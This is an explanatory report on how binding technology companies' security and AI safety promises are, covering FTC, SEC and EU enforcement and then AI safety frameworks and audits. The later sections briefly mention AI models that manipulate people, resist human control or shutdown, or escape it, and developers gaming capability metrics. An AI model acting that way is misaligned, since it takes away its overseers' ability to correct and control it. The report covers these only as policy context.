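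The order was due to end on 20 December 2022 unless the government sued Microsoft for violating it, which would have extended the term. If there was no such suit, the order expired about five months before May 2023, when hackers were using a stolen key to Microsoft's consumer account system, the successor to Passport. Nothing suggests that the expiry helped them.

The more important failure, Microsoft's decision to stop replacing its consumer keys in 2021, happened while the order was still in force. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2002) says the order covers "any multisite online authentication service", which appears to include the successor. An outside assessment should also have been due around the end of 2021. The order required only reasonable safeguards, so the lapse may not have violated it. If the assessor did notice that a five-year-old key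 still worked, the finding was not made public.

### Oracle's Java updates

Oracle made a more specific claim about Java, a program that runs games and other features on websites and was installed on more than 850 million computers. According to an FTC post for businesses, Oracle told people who updated Java that they would have "safe and secure access to the world of amazing Java content". But each update removed only the most recent earlier version, leaving any older ones installed. Attackers studied Oracle's security updates to find the weaknesses in those older versions, then wrote malicious software to exploit them.

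Oracle knew about the problem. The complaint described by the FTC (2015) quotes internal documents from 2011 that called the update mechanism "not aggressive enough or simply not working", but Oracle did not change it until August 2014. Its website advised customers to remove old versions but did not explain that the updates failed to do so.

The settlement required Oracle to warn people about old versions during an update and offer to remove them, and to publicise the problem on social media and its own website. Oracle paid no fine, although the order runs for twenty years, according to Inside Privacy's *Oracle Settles FTC Deception Charges*. The remedy still did some good because it fixed the fault on customers' computers as well as correcting Oracle's advertising.

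Oracle had defended its "Unbreakable" slogan in 2001 by redefining the word. That was much harder to do with its Java claim, which concerned a particular update, and anyone could look for the old versions on their own computer. Microsoft's "powerful online security" was closer to a slogan, and the FTC had to interpret it as a claim that the company took reasonable precautions. Because Microsoft settled, no court decided whether that interpretation was fair.

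### SEC v. SolarWinds

On 30 October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud, alleging that they had exaggerated the company's security. Russian spies had earlier used a hijacked SolarWinds update to get into government networks.

The most important evidence was a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, where the company said it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. The SEC alleged that, in internal messages and presentations, staff had described widespread failures, and that one server had the password "solarwinds123".

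In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer threw out most of the case but let the central fraud claim continue:

| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement's claims about passwords and access | Could go to trial | The claims were specific, and the company's own records appeared to contradict them |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts about SolarWinds' commitment to security | Dismissed | They were puffery |
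| Warnings about cyberattacks in financial filings | Dismissed | They described the risk in enough detail |
| The company's first announcements about the attack | Dismissed | They were fair, given how little it had had time to learn |
| Weak security as a failure of accounting controls | Dismissed | That law concerns financial controls |

SolarWinds wrote the Security Statement for customers, but investors could read it too, so the judge allowed a securities case based on it. A company therefore cannot avoid such a case by arguing that it made the false claim on a sales page rather than in its accounts.

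Puffery is praise too vague to sue over. Courts assume no sensible investor buys shares because a company says it cares about security, since nearly every company says so. "We enforce strong passwords" is not puffery, because it states a fact that is either true or false when the company says it. A pledge to put security first is also protected because it is about the future. It is fraudulent only if the speaker did not mean it at the time, which is very hard to prove.

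The rule is sensible in individual cases, because judges are badly placed to decide whether a chief executive sincerely cares about security. But it gives companies a perverse incentive to say less, because a statement carries more legal risk the more it tells customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024), a law firm's guide to the decision, warns that even informal remarks in blog posts can lead to fraud claims, and contrasts the general assurances that the court rejected as grounds for such claims with the specific ones it accepted. A cautious company could respond by improving its password security or by no longer describing it publicly.

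Gates's 2002 memo and Satya Nadella's "Do security." would almost certainly count as puffery. Microsoft's 2024 promise to retain 100% of its security logs was much closer to a statement a court could test. Microsoft later removed the percentage. No evidence links that change to legal advice, but the vaguer wording is safer for Microsoft and less useful to customers.

American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders also feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments, leading security chiefs to stop writing down the weaknesses they found. This objection is serious because a company cannot repair problems that nobody dares to record. But SolarWinds' internal records put it at legal risk mainly because of what it had told the public. A company that finds weak passwords but has never claimed to have strong ones gives the SEC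 far less basis for a case.

The case never went to trial. The two sides told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but on 20 November the SEC instead dropped the case in a form that bars it from bringing the same charges again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision only to "the exercise of its discretion", and McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the agreement does not explain what had changed. No one established whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. Shareholders, who had sued separately, obtained a $26 million settlement from SolarWinds in 2022.

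### Government contracts

Large customers can insist on the specific statements that companies have reason to avoid. In September 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use new software only if its maker attested in writing to following certain secure development practices, including protecting the systems used to build the software and checking for vulnerabilities before release. In March 2024 CISA published a standard form, which the chief executive or someone the chief executive had authorised had to sign. Knowingly lying on the form is a crime.

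The attestations left a large gap because agencies generally had to take the software maker's word. President Joe Biden tried to close it in January 2025, just before leaving office, by ordering CISA to collect supporting evidence and check it. President Donald Trump cancelled that part of the order in June. In January 2026 the budget office also withdrew the government-wide requirement for attestations, arguing that it was burdensome and had put paperwork ahead of security. Each agency now decides what to ask for, and may still use CISA's form. The budget office had a point about paperwork, since signing a form does not make code safer, but the government dropped the requirement without first trying the checks that would have made the attestations more valuable.

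A false statement in a government contract can still be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times what it lost, plus penalties. Since 2021 the Justice Department has made a point of using this law against contractors that misrepresent their security, though the first such settlement with a technology company came earlier:

| Company | Allegation | Settlement |
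|---|---|---|
| Cisco (2019) | It sold agencies video surveillance software with serious flaws that an employee of a partner company had reported in 2008 | $8.6 million |
| MORSECORP, a defence contractor (2025) | It reported a security score of 104 and left it in place for almost a year after a consultant calculated −142 | $4.6 million |
| Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines (2025) | It sold agencies machines with software vulnerabilities while claiming to meet security standards | $9.8 million |

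An insider can also file the lawsuit as a whistleblower on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the proceeds. In the Illumina case, a former employee received $1.9 million, and the Justice Department did not have to show that anyone had broken into a machine. The reward can lead insiders to reveal decisions that outsiders would otherwise never see. But the whistleblower must show that the company told the government something untrue in order to be paid. Andrew Harris's account of Microsoft's login weakness describes managers who refused to act on a warning, which would not be enough on its own.

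The settlement amounts are small for a large vendor. Illumina's annual revenue was more than $4 billion, so its settlement equaled about one day's sales. Losing the government as a customer would hurt far more, but the government can rarely threaten a dominant supplier with that, as FedRAMP's reluctant approval of Microsoft's GCC High cloud showed.

Even help with security can deepen that dependence. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft followed its 2021 White House pledge by giving agencies free trials of premium security products and consultants to install them. Once the trials ended, agencies would have found it costly and disruptive to switch to a competitor. In September 2025, 17 months after the Cyber Safety Review Board condemned Microsoft's security culture, the US General Services Administration announced a discount deal with the company that it expected to save agencies about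 $3 billion in a year. The deal may have been a good bargain, but it gave Microsoft little reason to think the Board's findings would lose it government business.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone further, with a law that does not depend on what companies promise. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Microsoft, Fortinet and Ivanti owe the same duties as a company that has never signed a pledge. The duties arrive in two main stages:

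| From | What makers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines |
| 11 December 2027 | Sell products with no known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years |

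The reporting duties already apply to products sold before the law took effect. The main duties will cover only products that makers put on the market from December 2027 or substantially change after that date. Old office VPN equipment will therefore be outside most of the law for years, even though attackers often exploit it.

Fortinet delayed telling the public about the FortiManager attacks for ten days. Under the first stage, it would now have to warn the authorities within a day and also inform affected users. The authorities would not have to publish the warning immediately, so the public could still learn late, but the company would no longer decide alone who needed to know.

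Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. Microsoft's maximum fine would be about $7 billion, based on its revenue of about $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Authorities can also order a product off the market. None of the other routes described here could cost a large vendor as much.

No one yet knows how often regulators will use these powers, because the first duties took effect less than three months ago. The Act also lets most manufacturers assess their own products, although firewalls need an outside assessor. It covers cloud services only where a product needs them to work. A separate EU law on network security covers cloud providers, and the 2023 theft of email from Exchange Online would probably have fallen mostly under that law.

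In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists opposed the 24-hour deadline, warning that it would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could steal or the governments themselves could exploit. The danger is real, and a deadline tied to the release of a patch would have reduced it. However, the deadline applies only to flaws that attackers are already using, so at least one hostile group knows about each of them before the authorities do.

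### Four conditions for a binding promise

The promises that have had legal force share up to four features:

- The company made a *specific claim* that could turn out to be false.
- Somebody *outside the company* could check it.
- A regulator, customer or other party *had the right to act*.
- Breaking the promise *cost more than it gained*.

Few cases have all four. The last column of the table compares the legal cost with what the company stood to gain, and excludes damage to its reputation.

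| Promise or duty | Specific claim | Outside check | Who could act | Cost above gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Only on the FTC's reading | Yes, but unpublished | FTC | Doubtful, with no fine |
| Java updates | Yes | Yes, on any user's computer | FTC | Doubtful, with no fine |
| SolarWinds' Security Statement | Yes | Only after the attack | SEC and shareholders | Unclear |
| Claims in federal contracts | Yes | Sometimes, through audits and whistleblowers | Justice Department and whistleblowers | Often for one contract, rarely for a large company |
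| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, set by law | Yes, though makers assess most products first | National authorities | Possible but untested |
| Gates's and Nadella's pledges | No | No | Nobody outside Microsoft | No |

Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to security, but its own directors decide how much to deduct, so the arrangement does not make the pledge binding in this sense.

The most common weakness of security promises is that breaking them costs too little. A company that thinks only of money will compare what it gains by breaking a promise with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If breaking the promise earns $50 million and the company sees a one-in-five chance that a regulator will catch it, the penalty has to exceed $250 million before keeping the promise is cheaper. Better checking would have the same effect as a larger fine. If the chance of detection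 rose to four in five, a penalty of just over $62.5 million would be enough. Most managers also care about customers and their own reputations, so they are less ready to cheat than this calculation implies. Even so, a modest fine for a rarely detected offence is unlikely to change much.

The right to act also doesn't guarantee enforcement, because the authority may choose not to use it. The SEC won the right to take its main claim against SolarWinds to trial, but then dropped the case.

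### The failure of Twitter's 2011 order

Twitter is a hard test of these conditions because it broke a promise that seemed to meet at least the first three. After hackers got into Twitter's internal systems twice, the FTC accused the company of misrepresenting its security. A 20-year order issued in March 2011 barred Twitter from misleading users about how it protected their private information. It also required the company to run a security programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years.

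In 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or e-mail address to protect their accounts. It gave reasons such as "Safeguard your account", according to the FTC. From 2014 to 2019 more than 140 million people supplied one. Twitter also used the details for advertising, matching them against lists that advertisers had uploaded. In May 2022 the FTC announced a $150 million penalty against Twitter for deceiving users and violating the 2011 order.

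The promise was specific enough and the FTC had the authority to act, but outside checking failed first. Several assessments should have taken place during the misuse, yet the public learned of it only when Twitter disclosed it in October 2019. The assessors probably missed it because they were examining a security programme. No intruder had broken in and the phone numbers never left the company, so an assessor could have found every security control working and still missed the broken promise. An outside check has to cover what the company told its users, which a general security review may not do.

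Outsiders also can't tell whether Twitter lost money by breaking its promise, because the FTC said that the advertisements had enriched the company by "multi-millions" but gave no total. The penalty came to just over $1 for each affected user and about 3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Twitter paid it eight years after the misuse began, and managers who considered the order in 2014 could reasonably have expected to leave the company before then.

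Twitter's successor, X Corp., disputes much of this account. Its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) blames engineering decisions that failed to keep two sets of data apart, and notes that Twitter disclosed and corrected the problem voluntarily. It also cites California courts that dismissed a lawsuit by users because Twitter's privacy policy had mentioned advertising, though the state's supreme court has since agreed to review that case. Twitter deserves credit for the disclosure. The privacy policy is a weaker defence, because few people entering a phone number to protect an account would check a legal document for other uses of it.

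If the misuse really was an accident, a larger fine might not have prevented it, because a company cannot weigh the cost of something it does not know it is doing. Fines would still have given Twitter a reason to look for such mistakes. An assessor who followed the phone numbers through its systems could have found this one.

The FTC tightened the terms in 2022. X must now answer the agency's written questions within 14 days under penalty of perjury, and the FTC must approve the outside assessor. X says it has answered more than 200 demand letters, and that an assessment covering the two years to May 2025 found no material violation. It says compliance has cost close to $17 million, or roughly $4 million a year. X wants the FTC to end the order, which otherwise has about 16 years to run. Its best argument is that the company has changed hands and the responsible executives have left. But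 a buyer takes on a company's obligations, and Elon Musk completed the purchase five months after the order took effect.

The FTC (2026) invited comments on the petition until 2 July and said its members would then vote. An Iowa-led group of 12 states supports X and privacy groups oppose it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The 2022 vote was unanimous, and the two Republican commissioners called the result an "excellent settlement", according to a letter to the FTC published by Senator Markey's office. In June 2026, a Supreme Court ruling ended FTC members' independence from the president (Law360, *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*), so a company under an order may now have more to gain from lobbying the White House.

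Swift (2026) predicts in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* that if X's petition succeeds, other large technology companies would probably ask for release from their own orders. In November a lawyer for Meta argued that only a federal court, not the FTC, has authority over Meta's $5 billion privacy settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

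## What the same companies promised on AI safety, and what they did, 2023–2026

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have all promised governments that they will develop AI safely. These promises are voluntary, so breaking one carries no penalty of its own. The companies made the two most important sets with other AI developers, to the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The summit opened 13 days after CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge for ordinary software.

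### The eight White House commitments

President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and three AI developers, Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI. The fact sheet from that day, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments:

1. Test AI systems before release, partly with independent experts.
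2. Share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model.
4. Help outsiders find and report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated content, for example with a watermark.
6. Publish what each system can do, where it falls short and what it is suitable for.
7. Give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
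8. Use AI to help with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

The third and fourth promises come under the heading "Building Systems that Put Security First", but the companies committed only to investing in protecting model weights and to considering security before releasing them. They did not promise to delay a model whose weights they could not protect.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023, among them IBM, Adobe, Salesforce and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model that only equalled GPT-4 without the commitments applying to it. The September version covered any model more powerful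 than the company's own best.

The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Biden's later executive order on AI has been rescinded, but the commitments have not.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

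The companies also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This commitment was more demanding than Bill Gates's 2002 memo, which asked staff to give up features rather than whole products.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, which leaves the companies several ways out. They choose their own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate". They can keep details secret if publishing them would reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They can also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public. The text defines that approach as everything in its eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise to stop in the fourth, so a company could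 argue that it may revise even that promise if it gives its reasons.

At the previous summit, held in Britain in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

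Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul agreement but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

### Public evidence on the White House commitments

The White House set up no system to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues checked all 16 signatories themselves. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to disclose.

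Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises. The companies had said they would "protect children", for instance, without saying what would count as doing so.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, IBM 53%, Salesforce 50% and Adobe 37%. The table shows how many indicators the six largest AI developers in the group met.

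| Commitment | Indicators | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Marking AI content | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Publishing abilities and limits | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
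| Research on social risks | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Help with major problems | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 23 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 24 |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. These figures include a zero for Palantir, a data-analysis company, but a table in the same paper gives it full marks. Using that score would raise the average to 23% and leave 10 companies at zero.

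A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. Google, for example, may well have a programme to catch employees who try to copy its models, but it scored no point because the researchers found no public document describing one. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could honour the other seven without publishing anything about them and still score badly. Some secrecy about how weights are protected is also sensible, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief.

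However, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights. Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats, and Microsoft and OpenAI described controls on who can access the weights. Other companies could probably have published as much without putting their models at risk. Meta's score of zero is partly excusable because it releases the weights of many of its models, but the commitment also covers weights it has not released.

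High scores can mislead too. Many companies got full scores for marking AI-made images and sound because they had no models that produced either. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the same company was doing something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned its point on protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

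The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies' practices already fitted the commitments. CISA's pledge raised the same problem.

Some companies published accounts of how they had kept the commitments, and these were not always reliable. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but publishing those documents was a separate commitment. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for people who report flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a page that lists each of its commitments beside the action it has taken, so readers can at least see its claims and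 check them.

### Grades in later audits

Later audits used different measures, so nobody knows whether Google's 77% or Microsoft's 73% has since risen or fallen. The best evidence of change comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and grades developers about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts examined nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

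| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 | Sharing information, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | D+ |

OpenAI's fall is smaller than it looks, because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the index's own text still lists it as a C+. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. In both editions, the worst grades were for controlling extremely capable AI. Every company got a D or an F in that category in the winter edition (Fortune, 2025), and the best grade in the summer edition was a D+.

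These grades depend much more on expert judgement than Wang and colleagues' scores do. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several panel members share its worries. A panel less concerned about such risks might have graded more generously. Mistral, a French developer that came last, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

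The facts behind the grades are easier to check. According to the institute, almost no developer obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some pay the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff were already using the model before outside testing finished. It also told the institute that no written rule requires it to notify anyone outside the company about a serious incident. Google says it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model poses a serious danger that the company has not brought under control.

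The index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon. The December 2025 transparency index from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) covers 13 companies, including Amazon but not Microsoft. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports on their main models, while the researchers compiled Anthropic's. Microsoft's 73% therefore describes its position at the end of 2024, and neither later audit updates it.

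### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Most of the signatories kept the promise to publish a safety framework, which had a deadline and a visible result. In August 2024 the AI evaluation nonprofit METR had only three frameworks to compare, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR (2025) added nine more in an update the following March. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the French summit. The timing is good evidence that the Seoul promise led them to write down policies they had not published before.

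Ten of the 16 original signatories appear in the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung published similar documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and China's Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, still had no framework in June 2026. The other two, Inflection and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, are not on METR's list. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also lists companies that joined later, up to February 2025.

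Most frameworks work in a similar way:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold for how much of that ability would be too much without extra protection.
3. It tests its models, ideally in a way that brings out everything they can do.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards against misuse and guards the weights more closely.
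5. If the safeguards are not good enough, it holds the model back or stops developing it.

Microsoft's framework has four risk levels. For biological and similar weapons, a model is at the "medium" level if it gives some help to an expert with a doctorate working on a known threat. It is at the "critical" level if, for example, it makes it significantly easier for a person with little skill to produce such a weapon. Microsoft says defining the thresholds in words gives it flexibility while the science is young. That is reasonable, since there is no agreed way to measure such help. But Microsoft also decides what counts as "significantly", so an outsider could rarely prove that a model had crossed the threshold.

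The next table shows what each company promised about stopping. A dash means neither METR nor the Future of Life Institute lists a later version.

| Company | First framework | Later versions | What METR found in December 2025 | What the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2025 | – | Conditions for halting both release and development | Not graded |
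| Google | May 2024 | 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025, 3.1 in April 2026 | Conditions for halting both | Earlier promises to pause effectively void |
| Amazon | February 2025 | – | Conditions for halting release only | Not graded |
| Meta | February 2025 | 1.1 in July 2025, version 2 in April 2026 | Conditions for halting both | Promise to pause weakened |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2 in April 2025 | Conditions for halting both | Safeguards may depend on what competitors do |
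| Anthropic | September 2023 | Several, including 3.0 in February 2026 and 3.2 in April 2026 | Conditions for halting both | Promise to pause alone replaced by a promise to consider it |

METR recorded whether a framework contained such conditions, while the institute's panel judged how firm they were. For Google, Meta and Anthropic, the panel also read newer versions than METR did. The last two columns may therefore differ partly because the reviewers applied different standards and partly because the frameworks changed.

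#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic made the clearest retreat. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 turned many such commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

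Anthropic strengthened other parts of the policy. It now promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any release that the company justifies largely by comparing itself with competitors. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's decisions than before, even though the company has given itself more discretion in making them.

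OpenAI built a similar exception into its framework in April 2025. The company may adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other developers' models already pose. To do so, it must find that the change does not raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than theirs. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

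The argument for such exceptions is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead, leaving the world no safer. This is a serious argument, particularly for a company that hopes to influence the rest of the industry. However, these companies already had competitors when they made their promises, and the Seoul text contains no exception for what competitors do. A promise to stop also matters most when stopping would hurt the company, which is usually when a competitor is close behind.

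#### Google and Meta

Google has added to its framework at each revision. The framework now covers models that manipulate people or resist human control, and some of its safeguards apply to models that only Google's staff use. It also recommends a security level for the weights of each kind of dangerous model, on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. A model that could automate AI research would need level 4, well above the level for one that could help with cyberattacks. But Google adopted only the scale's goals, not the specific measures that go with them, so outsiders cannot tell from the level which defences are in place.

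The framework has become vaguer about who approves Google's response to a dangerous model. Version 2.0 gave examples of the internal councils that would do so, while version 3.1 leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Google may be working just as hard as before, but outsiders have less to check its work against, as happened when Microsoft dropped the percentages from its Secure Future Initiative.

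In its first framework, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Version 2 has more detail on how a model might escape human control. It sets numerical test scores for some cyber risks but gives no comparable figures for chemical and biological risks. Meta's chief AI officer approves releases, and the framework gives the board no power over them. The panel credited Meta with better analysis of threats but marked it down for retreating from its commitment to pause development.

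#### Anthropic's restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human guidance. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software. The Future of Life Institute describes Mythos as one of the systems that their developers judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. A version with safeguards became publicly available in June.

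Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its most capable model, only two months after weakening its promise to pause. A company can evidently act more cautiously than its policy requires. But the restriction also brought Anthropic publicity and grateful customers, which partly made up for the lost sales. It also shows only that Anthropic would delay a release, which is a much easier decision than stopping development while competitors continue.

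### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public dispute over whether a large software company had broken its AI commitments concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model. Google released it to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In early April, a Google manager told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not yet published one because it considered the release "experimental". Google published a short summary about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April.

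In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, had organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. It said that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

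On a strict reading, Google has a case. The Seoul signatories promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but the text sets no deadline, so a report published a month late still counts. Companies also need only consider outside tests "as appropriate".

That defence makes the promise nearly useless to the people it was meant to protect. Customers need to know a model's risks before they rely on it, and labelling it "experimental" does not make it safer. Google had also promised the White House that it would test its systems before release, and without a report nobody outside the company could see what those tests had found. The late report suggests that Google put its launch date ahead of its disclosure promise when the two conflicted. It is not evidence that Google skipped the tests or that the model was dangerous.

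The drafters could have prevented the argument by explicitly requiring a report on or before the day of release. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of precision, along with regular public reports on what each company has done about each promise.

### Proposals in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three attached heavy conditions. Well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on terms each could verify, and none of the three companies offered to stop first. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger or end a pause.

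#### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, independence and task completion. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail a task if the only way to finish it is to get around a rule.

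Like Gates's memo, the draft makes a promise about priorities, but this one would be easier to test. Unlike with Microsoft's managers in 2002, researchers could give a model a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule, repeat the test thousands of times and count how often the model stops.

However, Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so its models' behaviour so far is not evidence for or against the code. The code also covers how models behave, not the management decisions that a security-first pledge governs. Microsoft could train a perfectly obedient model and still release it before finishing its safety tests, or leave its weights poorly protected.

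#### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

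They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better predictions mean lower perplexity. Models that predict text better generally also do better at other tasks, so an agreed minimum perplexity would act as a rough ceiling on ability.

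Such a limit would be far more specific than the thresholds in most safety frameworks. Whether a model gives "significant" help with a weapon is a matter of opinion, but two labs that test the same model on the same text should get the same perplexity. An outside body could run the test itself if it had access to the model and to text the developer had never seen.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but listed three objections: perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily manipulate it, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully, can make it much better at writing software,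 for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more powerful.

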